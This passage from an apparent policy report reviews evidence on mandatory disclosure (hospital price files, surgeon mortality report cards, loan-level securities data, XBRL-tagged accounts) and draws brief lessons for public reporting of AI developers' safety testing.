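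CMS rules for 2024 required every hospital to link to the file from the bottom of its home page and, from July of that year, to use one of the agency's standard layouts. Hospitals must now show whether each price applies to patients who stay overnight, outpatients or both. From 2025 they also had to put an estimated dollar amount beside each price given as a formula. CMS staff had been checking the files by hand and expect the standard layouts to let software do part of that work.

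CMS's *CY 2026 OPPS and Ambulatory Surgical Center Final Rule* (2025) soon replaced the estimates with actual payments. A hospital whose price depends on a formula must report the median, 10th percentile and 90th percentile of what it was paid over the past year or so, along with the number of payments used to calculate them. It must also name a senior official responsible for the accuracy of the file. Enforcement of these requirements began in April 2026.

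A template standardises the fields in a hospital's price file, but not the contracts that set the prices. *First Look at New Hospital Price Transparency Provisions*, by Claxton, Cotter and colleagues, examined prices for two common kinds of admission under the new rules. According to TechTarget's *Hospital price transparency is clearer, but gaps persist* (2026), it found that hospitals enter starting prices and final prices in the same field, so readers must search the notes to tell them apart. The new payment fields are often empty, partly because many of the listed prices are for treatments that no patient with that insurance had at that hospital.

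### Compliance and accuracy

Estimates of hospitals' compliance depend on who is counting. CMS officials put full compliance at 27% of hospitals in February 2021 and 70% in November 2022. PatientRightsAdvocate.org, a campaign group, applies a stricter test to a sample skewed towards large hospital chains. ConsumerAffairs' *Hospital price transparency is improving* reports that the group found 49.4% of 2,000 hospitals fully compliant in spring 2026, up from 21.1% in its previous report. Only 18% of the hospitals gave prices in dollars for at least half of their items, but 98.9% met the duty to give patients prices for shoppable services.

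Weak penalties may explain the slow start. The original maximum fine was $300 a day. A health-data executive quoted by CHCF (2021), a Californian health foundation, compared it to a flea on an elephant. CMS later raised the maximum to $5,500 a day for the largest hospitals. From 2021 to 2023 it reviewed 1,746 hospitals, took action against 1,287 and fined 14. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *More than half of hospitals still not fully compliant with price transparency*, attributes the recent improvement to stricter enforcement, though most of that enforcement still consists of warning letters. Hundreds of hospitals received warnings and one received a fine in the first six months of 2026, according to *Hospital price transparency in 2026* from Becker's Hospital Review.

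None of these figures measures whether the prices are accurate. GAO found that CMS checked whether hospitals had filled in the required fields but had not assessed whether the contents were accurate enough to use. CMS said it lacked the resources to check every file, and GAO suggested checking random samples. Two private data vendors told GAO that they already compare hospitals' files with insurers' files, which is possible only because the law requires both parties to a contract to disclose its price.

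### Who uses the data

Politicians promoted the rules as a way for patients to shop around, but many of the organisations GAO interviewed said patients rarely look at the prices. A patient who pays a fixed charge at any hospital in the plan gains nothing from finding a cheaper one. Patients also go where their doctor sends them. In KFF Health News' *Trump Required Hospitals To Post Their Prices for Patients*, the economist Zack Cooper describes research which found that people who needed an MRI scan passed, on average, six cheaper providers on the way to their appointment.

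The files are used mostly by businesses. Data vendors download them, clean them and sell the result. Insurers look for hospitals where they pay more than a competitor does, and hospitals look for insurers that pay other hospitals more. An executive at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Minnesota told KFF Health News that the insurer uses the data to check that it is competitive with other health plans. Before the 2024 template, GAO's interviewees said such use was occasional and small in scale, and expected it to grow.

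Employers that pay for their staff's health care may also read the published prices. In one lawsuit, an employer compared a hospital's published prices with its own claims records and alleged that the company running its health plan had kept discounts it should have passed on. Some of GAO's interviewees warned that workers may sue employers who ignore the data, much as they do over retirement fees.

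### What a price website did in New Hampshire

The most detailed evidence on prices comes from an older and simpler scheme, HealthCost, a website that New Hampshire opened in March 2007. It initially covered about 35 procedures, and the state calculated the prices itself from insurance claims. Patients entered a procedure, their insurer, their postcode and any remaining deductible (the amount they must pay before insurance contributes). The site then listed providers in order of what the patient would pay.

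*Equilibrium Effects of Health Care Price Information* (Brown) compares 70 types of X-ray and scan listed on the site with 219 that were not, using data on about two million visits between 2005 and 2011. Over five years, the site reduced the total cost of a visit by 3% and the patient's share by 5%. Patients who had not yet met their deductible saved about 10%.

Part of the saving came from patients switching to cheaper providers. The chance that a patient used one of the cheapest providers in the county rose by 6.5 percentage points, a large increase given that only about 8% of eligible patients consulted the website. Doctors may have used it when referring patients, but the claims do not record referrals.

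Sellers also cut their prices. To isolate this effect, Brown followed the price of the same procedure at the same provider for the same insurer. It fell by about 1% in the first two years and by 1.7% after that. The delay makes sense because insurers and providers renegotiate at most once a year. People who had never heard of the website shared in these savings. In 2010 Anthem, the state's largest insurer, publicly cited the site's figures in a dispute with Exeter Hospital and eventually won lower rates. Exeter may be unusual, though, because independent imaging centres cut their prices by 2.4% in the long run, while the change at hospitals was not statistically significant.

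Providers might have raised prices for the unlisted procedures to make up for lost income, which would exaggerate the effect. Brown therefore repeated the test with providers across the state border as the comparison and found a larger reduction, of almost 5%. Mathematica's *Moving Markets* likewise concludes that the state's efforts put pressure on expensive hospitals, but finds no direct change in how consumers behaved.

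Wider use of price websites might have lowered prices more. *An Empirical Model of Price Transparency and Markups in Health Care* (Brown, 2019) estimates, using a simulation, that prices would fall by 22% if every patient were fully informed. No real website has come close to that. The review *The impact of hospital price and quality transparency tools on healthcare spending* reports that such tools lowered laboratory prices by 1% to 4% in one study, and by about 14% among people who searched in another. The reduction reached about 27% where the insurer also refused to pay more than a set price, which gave patients a much stronger reason to compare prices.

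### Whether low prices rose under the federal rules

The federal files lack most of what made HealthCost useful to patients, so any effect on prices must come mainly from negotiations. The Congressional Budget Office predicted in 2022 that greater transparency would lead to "very small" price reductions, because the main cause of high prices is the market power of hospitals and doctors. An insurer that cannot leave a town's only hospital out of its network gains little from learning that other hospitals charge less. RAND's *Hospital Price Transparency Study*, whose data end before the standard template existed, found that private insurers and employers paid about 2.5 times Medicare's rates in 2022, much as in earlier rounds, and that market power explained most of the variation in prices.

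More recent work finds some change in prices. *Transparency, Repricing, and Price Convergence in Cancer Care* tracks negotiated prices for 89 billing codes at 228 hospitals from December 2021 to June 2024. It found that the yearly change in prices, after inflation, was 0.82 points lower where disclosure of prices for specific services was 10 percentage points more extensive. Disclosure may not have caused this difference, since hospitals may disclose more where competition was already pushing prices down. Yaraghi and Pan (2025) also report measurable effects, but only for certain services and some patients, chiefly those paying out of pocket.

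Publishing prices can also help sellers. A hospital that discovers its neighbour is paid twice as much for the same scan has a good argument for a higher price. Competitors that can see each other's prices may also find it easier to keep them high without discussing them, a risk economists raised before the rules existed. KFF Health News mentions a study of a New York scheme in which providers' billed charges rose slightly.

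Turquoise Health's *Is price transparency helping* suggests that high prices fell by 6.3% a year and low prices rose by 3.4% a year. The company, which sells price data and so has an interest in the answer, examined 37 services at more than 200 hospitals in the ten largest American cities over the same period as the cancer study. Prices drew closer together in about 83% of the local markets. TechTarget reports that prices in the remaining markets fell at every level, and the lowest fell most.

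This kind of convergence does not necessarily save money. In an invented example, an expensive hospital charges $3,000 for a scan and a cheap one charges $1,000. After a year of price changes at Turquoise Health's rates, the first charges $2,811 and the second $1,034. If half the patients use each hospital, the average price falls from $2,000 to about $1,923. If only about 15% use the expensive one, the savings and increases cancel out, and below that share total spending rises.

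Some of the convergence may not be real. A price can land in the top group because of an error in an early file or one unusual contract, and such a price will tend to look more normal later, with or without the law. The rule also took effect nationwide at once, so there are no unaffected hospitals for comparison. New Hampshire's experience is more reassuring. The gap between high and low negotiated prices there narrowed by 16% while the average fell, although the state's site served patients as well as negotiators.

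When AI developers publish their safety practices, their rivals will see them too. Developers with weak safeguards may feel pressure to match the others, but a careful developer that learns it spends more on safety than its competitors may decide to spend less.

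## Surgeons' death rates published for patients and referring doctors

Unlike a hospital's prices, the quality of its surgeons has to be estimated. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing such estimates for heart bypass surgery, in which a surgeon routes blood around a blocked artery. Their tables, which became known as report cards, gave the share of each hospital's and each surgeon's patients who died, adjusted for how ill the patients had been.

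Patients usually choose a heart surgeon on the recommendation of a cardiologist, a heart specialist who assesses the blockage but does not perform bypass operations. Cardiologists are therefore the main intermediaries between surgeons' published death rates and patients, and few mandatory disclosures have such expert readers.

New York first published hospitals' death rates in December 1990 and added individual surgeons' rates about a year later. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992 (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues 2003, *Is More Information Better?*). The figures arrive late. New York published its 1999 results in September 2002, so patients that autumn had to rely on results nearly three years old (Cutler, Huckman and Landrum 2004, *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*).

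### How risk adjustment can reverse a ranking

A surgeon who takes the most difficult cases will lose more patients than an equally good surgeon who takes easy ones. To allow for this, New York records whether each bypass patient died in hospital and which of roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes or kidney failure, the patient had beforehand. A statistical model uses the whole state's records to estimate each patient's chance of dying if an average surgeon had operated. Adding up these chances for all of a surgeon's patients gives the surgeon's expected number of deaths. The surgeon's risk-adjusted death rate is the actual number of deaths divided by the expected number, multiplied by the state's average death rate.

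Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the state's average death rate is 3%.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine patients (1% chance of dying) | 100 | 175 |
| Severely ill patients (9% chance of dying) | 100 | 25 |
| Expected deaths | 10 | 4 |
| Actual deaths | 8 | 6 |
| Raw death rate | 4% | 3% |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 2.4% | 4.5% |

Surgeon A lost more patients but is the better surgeon, because an average surgeon would have lost ten of the same 200 people.

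The adjusted rate is a rough estimate because deaths are rare. One more death would raise surgeon B's rate from 4.5% to 5.25%. Both states therefore also mark results that differ from expectations by more than chance would explain. The adjustment also depends on records supplied by the hospitals and surgeons being assessed. A hospital that records more of its patients' illnesses raises its expected number of deaths, which improves its score.

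### What cardiologists did with the report cards

Schneider and Epstein (1996), in *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care*, surveyed a random half of Pennsylvania's cardiologists and heart surgeons in 1995. All the surgeons and 82% of the cardiologists knew of the state's guide, but 87% of the cardiologists said it had little or no influence on whom they recommended. Fewer than 10% of the doctors who knew of it had discussed it with more than 10% of their bypass candidates. They complained that the risk adjustment was inadequate (79%), that the guide measured only deaths (78%) and that hospitals and surgeons supplied unreliable data (53%).

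Cardiologists in New York were somewhat more receptive. In an early survey, *Public Release of Cardiac-Surgery Outcomes Data in New-York*, 38% of 450 respondents said the reports had affected their referrals "very much" or "somewhat". Nearly all (94%) found the reports easy to read, so the format did not limit their influence. The reports were not much more influential after two decades of publication. *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists* (Brown, Epstein and Schneider, 2013) found that, among the state's cardiologists surveyed in 2011, 25% reported a moderate or substantial influence on their referrals and 71% had not discussed the report with any patient.

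Doctors may not describe their own referrals accurately, so records of where patients went are better evidence. In *Effects of report cards on referral patterns to cardiac surgeons* (2010), Andrew Epstein, who is not the Epstein of the surveys, examined referrals around the May 2002 edition of Pennsylvania's report card. To estimate what would have happened without it, he simulated a report card from comparable data in Florida, which published none. According to his estimates, as reported in *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021), referrals to low-mortality surgeons changed by 0.0 percentage points (standard error 0.8) and referrals to high-mortality surgeons fell by 0.3 points (standard error 0.4). A shift of more than about 1.6 points towards low-mortality surgeons is therefore unlikely.

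The cardiologists seem to have known much of this already. *Public release of hospital quality data for referral practices in Germany* notes, in discussing Epstein's work, that patients were less likely to go to high-mortality surgeons even without a report card. But Pennsylvania had published several earlier editions, so Epstein measured the effect of one more, which may be smaller than the effect of the first.

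Some studies do find that patients moved away from surgeons and hospitals with high death rates. Prang and colleagues list one from New York in which a higher published death rate lowered a surgeon's odds of being chosen by about 7% to 8%. Cutler and colleagues found that New York hospitals marked as having high mortality lost about 5 of their roughly 50 bypass patients a month in the following year. Hospitals marked as having low mortality did not clearly gain patients. The decline at high-mortality hospitals was mostly among healthier patients, who may have had more time to look elsewhere. However, surgeons at those hospitals may also have operated less or stopped altogether, so the decline was not necessarily a response by patients or cardiologists.

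More recent evidence suggests that patients respond to online reviews of surgeons but not to state report cards. Li, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing the Impact of Online Ratings and Report Cards on Patient Choice*, studied about 10,700 bypass operations in Pennsylvania from 2008 to 2017. A good score on the state's report card had no detectable effect on which surgeon a patient used. But patients would travel about one mile farther for a surgeon with a high rating on Vitals, a website where patients review doctors, than for one with a low rating. Vitals asks about things like waiting times and bedside manner, and researchers disagree about whether such ratings reflect surgical skill.

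Less specialised doctors may have more to learn from published results. In the German study, general practitioners rated hospital performance reports more favourably than specialists did. The effect on their referrals may still be small. *The use of quality information by general practitioners*, a Dutch study, found no overall change in referrals among 26 participating doctors, although they sent slightly more breast cancer patients to hospitals with better medical scores.

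### Patients whom surgeons avoided

In Schneider and Epstein's survey, 63% of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of the cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Kolstad points out in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (2013) that report cards were highly contentious at the time, so doctors who disliked them may have exaggerated the harm.

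Risk adjustment can remove the reason to avoid difficult cases only for risks that the model includes. Suppose ten patients are frail in a way that the form does not record, so the model gives each a 9% chance of dying when the true chance is 20%. A surgeon who accepts all ten should expect two deaths, but the model predicts only 0.9. Dranove and colleagues add that even a model that is right on average may not reassure a cautious surgeon, because a few unlucky deaths can hurt a reputation more than a few lucky survivals can help it. Weak surgeons also have another reason to prefer healthy patients, because their results with those patients look almost as good as other surgeons' results.

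Dranove and colleagues tested whether surgeons acted on these incentives by comparing trends in New York and Pennsylvania with trends in other states, using Medicare's records of older patients from 1987 to 1994. They used patients' hospital bills from the year before treatment to measure how ill they had been. Surgeons can decline patients for bypass surgery because it is usually planned, but hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack. The researchers therefore followed everyone who entered hospital with a heart attack, whether or not a surgeon operated.

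After publication began, bypass patients in the two states were healthier than expected from the trend elsewhere, judging by their previous hospital bills, which were about 4% to 5% lower. Heart attack patients showed no such change. The share of heart attack patients who had bypass surgery within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from about 13%. All of the increase was among people who had not been in hospital the year before.

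Sicker patients, meaning those who had been in hospital the year before, fared much worse. They received fewer angioplasties, in which a doctor opens the artery from the inside. Their readmissions for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, compared with an average rate of 9.4% among all heart attack patients. Average hospital spending rose by about 4%. One benefit was that teaching hospitals treated more of the severely ill, which suggests better matching of patients to hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

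They then repeated the analysis using only people who had had bypass surgery, as earlier, more favourable studies had. In that group, the share who died within a year fell by about one percentage point. Anyone who looked only at the published death rates would have concluded that care was improving.

The size of the harm is hard to explain. Among sicker patients, the angioplasty rate fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points and the bypass rate barely changed, yet readmissions for heart failure rose by 2 percentage points. Missed operations alone could hardly cause that many readmissions. Dranove and colleagues attribute the rest to delays and other changes in care, but something unrelated in the two states could also have contributed. The increase in heart failure persisted, however, when they compared the two states only with their neighbours and when they allowed for a separate trend in New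 York and Pennsylvania.

Other researchers reached different conclusions from data on the same period. A team at Duke University, also using national Medicare records, found no evidence that access to bypass surgery had declined in New York, according to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*. Cutler and colleagues found that hospitals flagged for high mortality did not treat fewer high-risk patients afterwards. But they compared hospitals within New York, so they could not have detected a reluctance to treat these patients if all the state's hospitals shared it.

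Concern about avoidance has since spread to angioplasty, for which several states also publish results. Wang, Wadhera and Bhatt (2018) argue in *Public reporting of percutaneous coronary interventions* that public reporting in the United States has not improved patients' outcomes and may have led doctors to avoid life-saving procedures.

### Surgeons who learned how they compared

Report cards can also improve surgery without changing where patients go. Kolstad describes a large New York hospital that already reviewed its own cases carefully. Its staff learned from the state's figures that their patients had been less ill than they had believed, so the hospital's death rate was worse than it had seemed. The hospital analysed and changed its practice, and its adjusted death rate fell.

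Cutler and colleagues found a similar pattern across the state. In the year after New York first marked a hospital as having high mortality, its adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, from an average of 3.8% before. Some of this drop was probably due to chance, because a hospital is more likely to be marked after an unusually bad spell. They also cite a study which found that between 1990 and 1992, bypass deaths fell about as fast in Massachusetts, which had no report card, as in New York.

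Kolstad tried to separate surgeons' fear of losing patients from their own wish to do well as reasons for improving. The data cover 89,406 bypass operations in Pennsylvania between 1994 and 2003, before and after a report card published in May 1998. Surgeons know how many of their patients died, but not how many of them an average surgeon would have lost. Kolstad therefore treated the gap between a surgeon's adjusted and raw death rates as the new information in the report card. In the example above, the report card would be good news for surgeon A and bad news for surgeon B, who knew of a 3% death rate and would learn that the adjusted rate was 4.5%.

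Kolstad estimated the financial pressure on surgeons separately. He modelled how patients chose between surgeons, using distance, published results and other features, and then simulated each surgeon's number of patients with and without the report card. In the simulation, surgeons who lost patients because of the report card lost an average of 1.3 a quarter, and those who gained patients gained an average of 2.5. The average surgeon performed about 30 operations a quarter, so the financial pressure on most surgeons was modest.

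Surgeons who got the worst news reduced their adjusted death rates by about 0.9 percentage points more than surgeons who learned little. Good news had no clear effect once Kolstad allowed for each surgeon's starting rate. In the model, surgeons' response to learning how they compared lowered the statewide death rate by 0.45 points, from a starting rate of 3.42%. That is nearly four times the effect of financial pressure from the prospect of gaining or losing patients, which lowered the rate by 0.12 points.

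Kolstad also checked whether surgeons had taken easier patients, by looking at diabetes and other characteristics that the state recorded but did not use in its adjustment. Surgeons with the worst news reduced their share of patients with at least one of these characteristics by 4 to 8 percentage points, from an average of 31%. Since the characteristics barely affected the risk of death, this change could explain only about 5% of the improvement. But the test cannot detect selection on anything the state did not record, and the data include only patients who had surgery, so they don't show what happened to people whom surgeons turned away.

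Several other features of the study make its fourfold ratio uncertain. It has no comparison state. Surgeons who received bad news often already had high death rates, some of which would have fallen by chance. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect of the worst news from about 2.7 points to 0.9. The analysis also covers only surgeons still operating in the state in 2000, by which time 63% of the worst-performing fifth had left. The news may not have been entirely new, either. Kolstad says that Pennsylvania's earlier reports did not circulate widely, but every surgeon in Schneider and Epstein's survey knew of the guide three years before the 1998 edition.

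If surgeons mainly want to do well, a state could send them their results privately and remove much of the reason to avoid risky patients. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* cites a questionnaire in which 90% of heart and chest surgeons wanted individual results collected but not made public. But Kolstad's findings do not show that private reports would work as well, because the study counts every motive other than money as a wish to do well, including concern about a public ranking. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012) concludes from two other studies that only public report cards improve care or lead surgeons to select patients.

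### Making a score harder to improve by selection

Surgeons can lower their published death rates by operating better or by choosing healthier patients, so publication encourages both. Which is easier depends on the surgeon. One with an obvious fault in technique may fix it, while one who cannot find a fault can still decline frail patients. The same surgeon may do both, which is why Kolstad could find better results among people who had surgery while Dranove and colleagues found worse results among sicker people with heart disease. The two studies also cover different years, and the early harm may have faded.

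Dranove and colleagues suggest reporting on every patient who arrives with an illness, not just those who have an operation. A hospital then cannot improve its record on heart attacks by declining to operate, because the patient is still counted. Pennsylvania later added a report of this kind. Prang and colleagues list a study of a similar measure in the Italian region of Lazio, which published how quickly its hospitals treated broken hips. The proportion of patients who had surgery within 48 hours rose by about a third relative to a comparison group.

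Reviews of public reporting across medicine disagree about how much it achieves. Prang and colleagues examined 45 studies, only nine of them experiments, and found moderate evidence that public reporting encourages hospitals to improve. The "moderate" rating is based on how many studies found a benefit, not on how large the benefit was. Metcalfe, Rios Diaz and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of public release of performance data on the behaviour of healthcare*, judged the evidence inadequate to guide policy.

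Just as surgeons can lower their published death rates by choosing healthier patients, AI developers that choose which safety tests to report can improve their published scores by picking easier tests. A fixed set of tests that an outside evaluator runs on every frontier model would make this harder. It would also let developers compare their models with their rivals', which they cannot do when reports are based on different tests.

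## Loan-level data and tagged accounts for professional investors

If detailed disclosure works for anyone, it should work for professional investors. They read technical documents for a living, many have software that does part of the reading, and they lose money when they misjudge a bond. Cardiologists can understand a surgeon's death rate, but most already have opinions about the surgeons they work with, and they don't lose money when they make a poor referral.

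### What a pool average hides

An asset-backed security is a bond whose payments come from a pool of loans. For example, a lender might make thousands of car loans and sell them to a separate legal entity, which pays for them by issuing bonds. As borrowers repay their loans, the entity passes the money on to the bondholders. It usually divides the bonds into layers called tranches. The senior tranche gets paid first and the junior ones absorb the first losses, so the senior tranche can be much safer than the loans behind it.

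A lender that expects to sell a loan has less reason to check whether the borrower can repay. *Enhancing loan quality through transparency* (Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman, 2017) cites several studies which found that lenders' checks became laxer for this reason before the 2008 financial crisis. Buyers of bonds backed by a pool of loans could not easily tell, because they usually saw only summaries of the pool. For example, *Asset-Level Transparency and the (E)valuation of Asset-Backed Securities* (Neilson, Ryan and colleagues, 2021) reproduces an American prospectus from 2015 that covers 72,383 car loans. The prospectus gives an average credit score of 632 and an average loan of 107% of the car's value, with tables showing how many loans fall into each band.

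Such summaries do not show risk layering, which is when the same borrower carries several risks at once. In each of two invented pools of 100 equal-sized car loans, 20 borrowers have a low credit score (560, against 720 for the rest) and 20 loans are large for the car (130% of its value, against 90% for the rest).

| | Pool A | Pool B |
|---|---|---|
| Average credit score | 688 | 688 |
| Average loan as a share of the car's value | 98% | 98% |
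| Loans with neither risk (2% chance of default) | 60 | 80 |
| Loans with one risk (5% chance) | 40 | 0 |
| Loans with both risks (20% chance) | 0 | 20 |
| Expected defaults | 3.2 | 5.6 |

The two pools have the same averages and the same tables of scores and loan sizes, but pool B should have 75% more defaults because the two risks compound. If the risks only added up, a borrower with both would have an 8% chance of default, and the pools would be equally risky. A buyer needs a list of individual loans to tell the pools apart.

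### What European banks learned about their own loans

Euro-area banks can borrow cheaply from the European Central Bank (ECB) using asset-backed securities as collateral. In January 2013 the ECB began requiring banks that do this to report every quarter on every loan behind the securities. A bank that does not report cannot borrow against them, a much stronger penalty than the small fines American hospitals first faced.

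For loans to small and medium-sized firms, the ECB's template has 48 compulsory fields, such as whether the borrower has defaulted, and 65 optional ones, such as the borrower's sales. A bank that leaves a field empty must enter a code explaining why, for example that it does not collect the information or that it keeps it in a different system. The early hospital price files had no such codes to explain blank cells. A central body, the European DataWarehouse, collects the reports, checks them for excessive gaps and suspicious changes, and makes them available to investors, credit raters and regulators.

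Ertan and colleagues studied 974,717 loans that 37 banks in seven countries made to such firms between 2009 and 2014. They compared the loans a bank made after it began reporting with earlier loans in the same pool, adjusting for interest rates, collateral and other features. The later loans were 2.0 percentage points less likely to be in default, and the average default rate was 7%. Borrowers also fell behind by smaller amounts on the later loans.

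The later loans were younger, though, so they had had less time to default. The results were similar when the researchers adjusted for age, but another test deals with the problem better. Because banks joined the scheme at different times, the researchers could compare loans made in the first half of 2013 by banks that were already reporting with loans made in the same months by banks that joined later. Loans from the reporting banks were 0.9 percentage points less likely to default, a reduction of about a sixth. This estimate is less than half the first and probably more reliable. The early reporters had more bad loans and lower profits than the other banks, so the difference does not simply reflect better banks joining first.

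The cost of insuring against a bank's default fell by about a fifth after the bank began to report, and the yields on its bonds fell too. This suggests that the banks as a whole became safer. If they had only put good loans into the pools and kept bad ones elsewhere, as surgeons can improve their results by choosing healthier patients, their overall risk would not have fallen. Compared with similar banks that did not report, the fall in insurance cost was clear for five-year insurance but not for one-year. Only 11 banks had usable insurance prices, so this evidence is weaker than the loan data.

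It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from people reading the data. More than 160 institutions subscribed to it, but few were looking to buy new bonds of this kind, because banks were keeping about 90% of them to use as collateral. Investors had other reasons to read the data, since many still held older bonds and wanted to assess the banks. Banks whose loans were easy to compare with similar loans from rivals improved more than others, which suggests that scrutiny had some effect.

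Filling in the template seems to have mattered at least as much. Specialists at two large banks and the DataWarehouse told the researchers that banks had never collected some items, and had kept others on paper or in branch systems where loan officers made little use of them. Banks that completed more fields improved more. The default rate fell by about 1 point more at a bank at the 75th percentile for completeness than at one at the 25th. When banks are ranked by ease of comparison with rivals, the equivalent difference is 0.4 points. Neither figure proves causation, because a well-run bank may both complete its forms and choose its borrowers carefully. But Kang, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman (2020) found that under the same rule a bank's loan terms became more alike across its regions, as one would expect if its head office had started to use data from the branches.

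A documentation duty might benefit an AI developer in the same way if it made the developer run a test it had never run. The duty would help less if the developer only had to write up results it already had. Safer lending may also have had a downside that the study did not measure, because cautious banks can turn away heavily indebted firms that need credit.

### What American investors did with loan records

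Since November 2016, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required issuers of certain publicly sold asset-backed securities to file data on every loan in a standard machine-readable format. Seventeen issuers of car-loan securities had objected, arguing that a single loan was immaterial in such a large pool. Issuers also feared that the data would reveal borrowers' identities and let competitors work out their credit-scoring formulas. Several large investors replied that without the data they could not assess risk layering, where one loan combines several risk factors.

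Car loans are the best test of the rule, because issuers of commercial mortgage securities already published loan data and nobody was selling new home-loan securities of the kind the rule covers. Neilson and colleagues compared 317 car-loan deals from 2013 to 2018 with 269 deals the rule didn't cover, most of them backed by credit card debt.

Investors demand a higher yield when they expect more defaults, so if they understand the loans, pools with higher initial yields should later have more defaults. Before the rule, after accounting for other features of the deals, initial yields explained only 2% of the remaining variation in car-loan defaults over the next six months. After the rule, they explained 19%. For deals the rule didn't cover, the figure rose from 1% to 3%.

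Credit ratings for car-loan deals improved almost identically, from 3% to 19%. The improvement is surprising because the rating agencies could already get loan records from issuers on request, and none of the three largest changed its methods much. The researchers infer that the agencies took more care once investors could check their work.

The improvement came almost entirely from pools with a lot of risk layering, as one would expect from the invented example. The researchers counted a loan as layered if it had at least three of five warning signs, such as a low credit score or no proof of income. In pools with few such loans, neither yields nor ratings became better at predicting defaults. One weakness is that loan records did not exist for the older deals, so the researchers had to assume that each issuer's earlier pools were about as layered as its later ones. *Auto ABS Loan-Level Data*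 (Yang, Zhang and Zhang, 2022) also found that statistical models forecast car-loan defaults much more accurately when they used the new records.

Download records also provide direct evidence that investors obtained the files. An issuer publishes a preliminary prospectus about eight days before it fixes the final terms. For 24 car-loan deals, an average of 149 internet addresses per deal downloaded the prospectus in that time, 126 downloaded the loan file and 78 downloaded both. If every investor used a single address, 52% of those who downloaded the prospectus also downloaded the loan file (78 of 149). If investors often used different addresses for the two documents, the share could be as high as 85% (126 of 149). Some of the addresses may have belonged to data vendors or competitors, and a download does not prove that anyone analysed the file. Even so, few disclosure rules have evidence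 of such wide use at the time of a decision.

Unlike in Europe, the loans did not get better. Defaults in car-loan pools rose by 72% after the rule, compared with 24% in the other pools. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but the researchers could not explain it. Something other than the rule may have made yields and defaults in car lending move together more closely. But the link strengthened sharply just after the rule took effect, and a test with a false start date in 2014 showed no similar improvement.

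One possible reason for the contrast with Europe is that American car lenders already knew their borrowers well. They told the SEC that their loan data were among their most important business assets. They also gained little financially from the rule, since the yields investors demanded on car-loan deals fell by only about 0.09 percentage points relative to other deals, and that estimate is imprecise.

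The rule has also had drawbacks. Some investors hold the safest tranches almost like cash and pay extra for the convenience. Schmidt and Zhang (2024) studied this premium in *Loan-Level Disclosure and the Convenience Yield of Asset-Backed Securities*. According to a summary by Neilson and colleagues, an earlier version of the work showed that loan-level disclosure made these tranches less useful as collateral.

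Issuers can avoid the rule by selling privately to large investors. About two-thirds of the deals in Neilson and colleagues' initial sample were private. Home-loan securities without government backing have not been offered publicly since June 2013, according to the Structured Finance Association (2025), an industry group. The SEC adopted the rule more than a year later, so the loan-level requirement cannot have driven these securities out of the public market. However, Latham & Watkins, a law firm, reports that market participants blame the requirement for keeping them out.

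### Tagged accounts and the cost of using them

Software can read a loan file easily because every loan has the same fields. Company accounts are harder because firms use different words for similar items. Between 2009 and 2011, the SEC phased in a requirement for listed companies to tag their accounts in XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). A tag is a label from a standard dictionary that a company attaches to a figure. For example, a tag can identify 4,200 as net income, whatever heading the company prints beside it. Software can then collect net income from thousands of companies without anyone retyping it.

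The SEC intended the change to reduce the time, money and skill needed to turn published information into something a reader can use. The information in the accounts stayed the same, so the change helps to show how much the difficulty of reading them matters.

The early tagged files were of poor quality. *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions* (Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim, 2018) cites a comparison of the first files with the published accounts, which found errors in about a quarter of the files. The dictionary had more than 15,000 standard tags, but companies could create their own when none seemed to fit. Another study cited in the paper found that 40% of the custom tags in a sample of early filings were unnecessary, because a standard tag already existed. A program that searches for the standard tag will miss a figure under a custom one. Users needed financial expertise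 to notice and correct such problems, and technical skill to build software that could use the files.

Bhattacharya and colleagues used trading records from 982 investment institutions to see who benefited. After tagging began, small institutions reacted more strongly and quickly to annual reports, relative to large ones. The shares they chose around the time of a filing also did better than before, relative to those chosen by large institutions. The gains were bigger where a company's report was complex. Large institutions had less to gain because many already had research departments and software to process company accounts. Morgan Stanley, for example, had its own system for converting accounts into a comparable form.

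Individual investors seem to have fared worse, at least at first. Bhattacharya and colleagues cite early evidence that the information gap between them and institutions widened after the mandate, although another study found that tagged filings attracted more individual shareholders. The main beneficiaries were probably readers with enough skill to use the files but not enough money to have built the same data themselves. Small evaluators and medium-sized business customers are in a similar position when they read AI safety reports.

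Making accounts easier to read can also change what companies disclose. Blankespoor (2019), in *The Impact of Information Processing Costs on Firm Disclosure Choice*, found that companies put more numbers in the footnotes to their accounts under the XBRL rules. This effect on disclosers came from the format, and it suggests that companies consider how easily readers can use a figure when they decide whether to provide it.

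### Analysts whose clients could check them

An older American reform made filings easier to get without changing their format for readers. In the early 1990s, an investor who wanted a company's full accounts could visit an SEC reading room in Chicago, New York or Washington, or pay a data service. One service would have charged $145 in page fees for Ford's 1994 annual report. Between 1993 and 1996, the SEC moved companies in ten waves to EDGAR, its electronic filing system. From January 1994, anyone with an internet connection could read the electronic filings for free.

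The SEC assigned companies to waves at random, after taking account of their size. This makes the reform close to a randomised trial, which is rare for a disclosure rule. In *Do Corporate Disclosures Constrain Strategic Analyst Behavior?*, Chang, Ljungqvist and Tseng (2020) used the reform to study brokerage analysts, who forecast companies' earnings and advise clients on which shares to buy. Analysts' forecasts tend to be too high. Optimism keeps an analyst on good terms with a company's managers, and the analyst's employer may hope to win business from that company.

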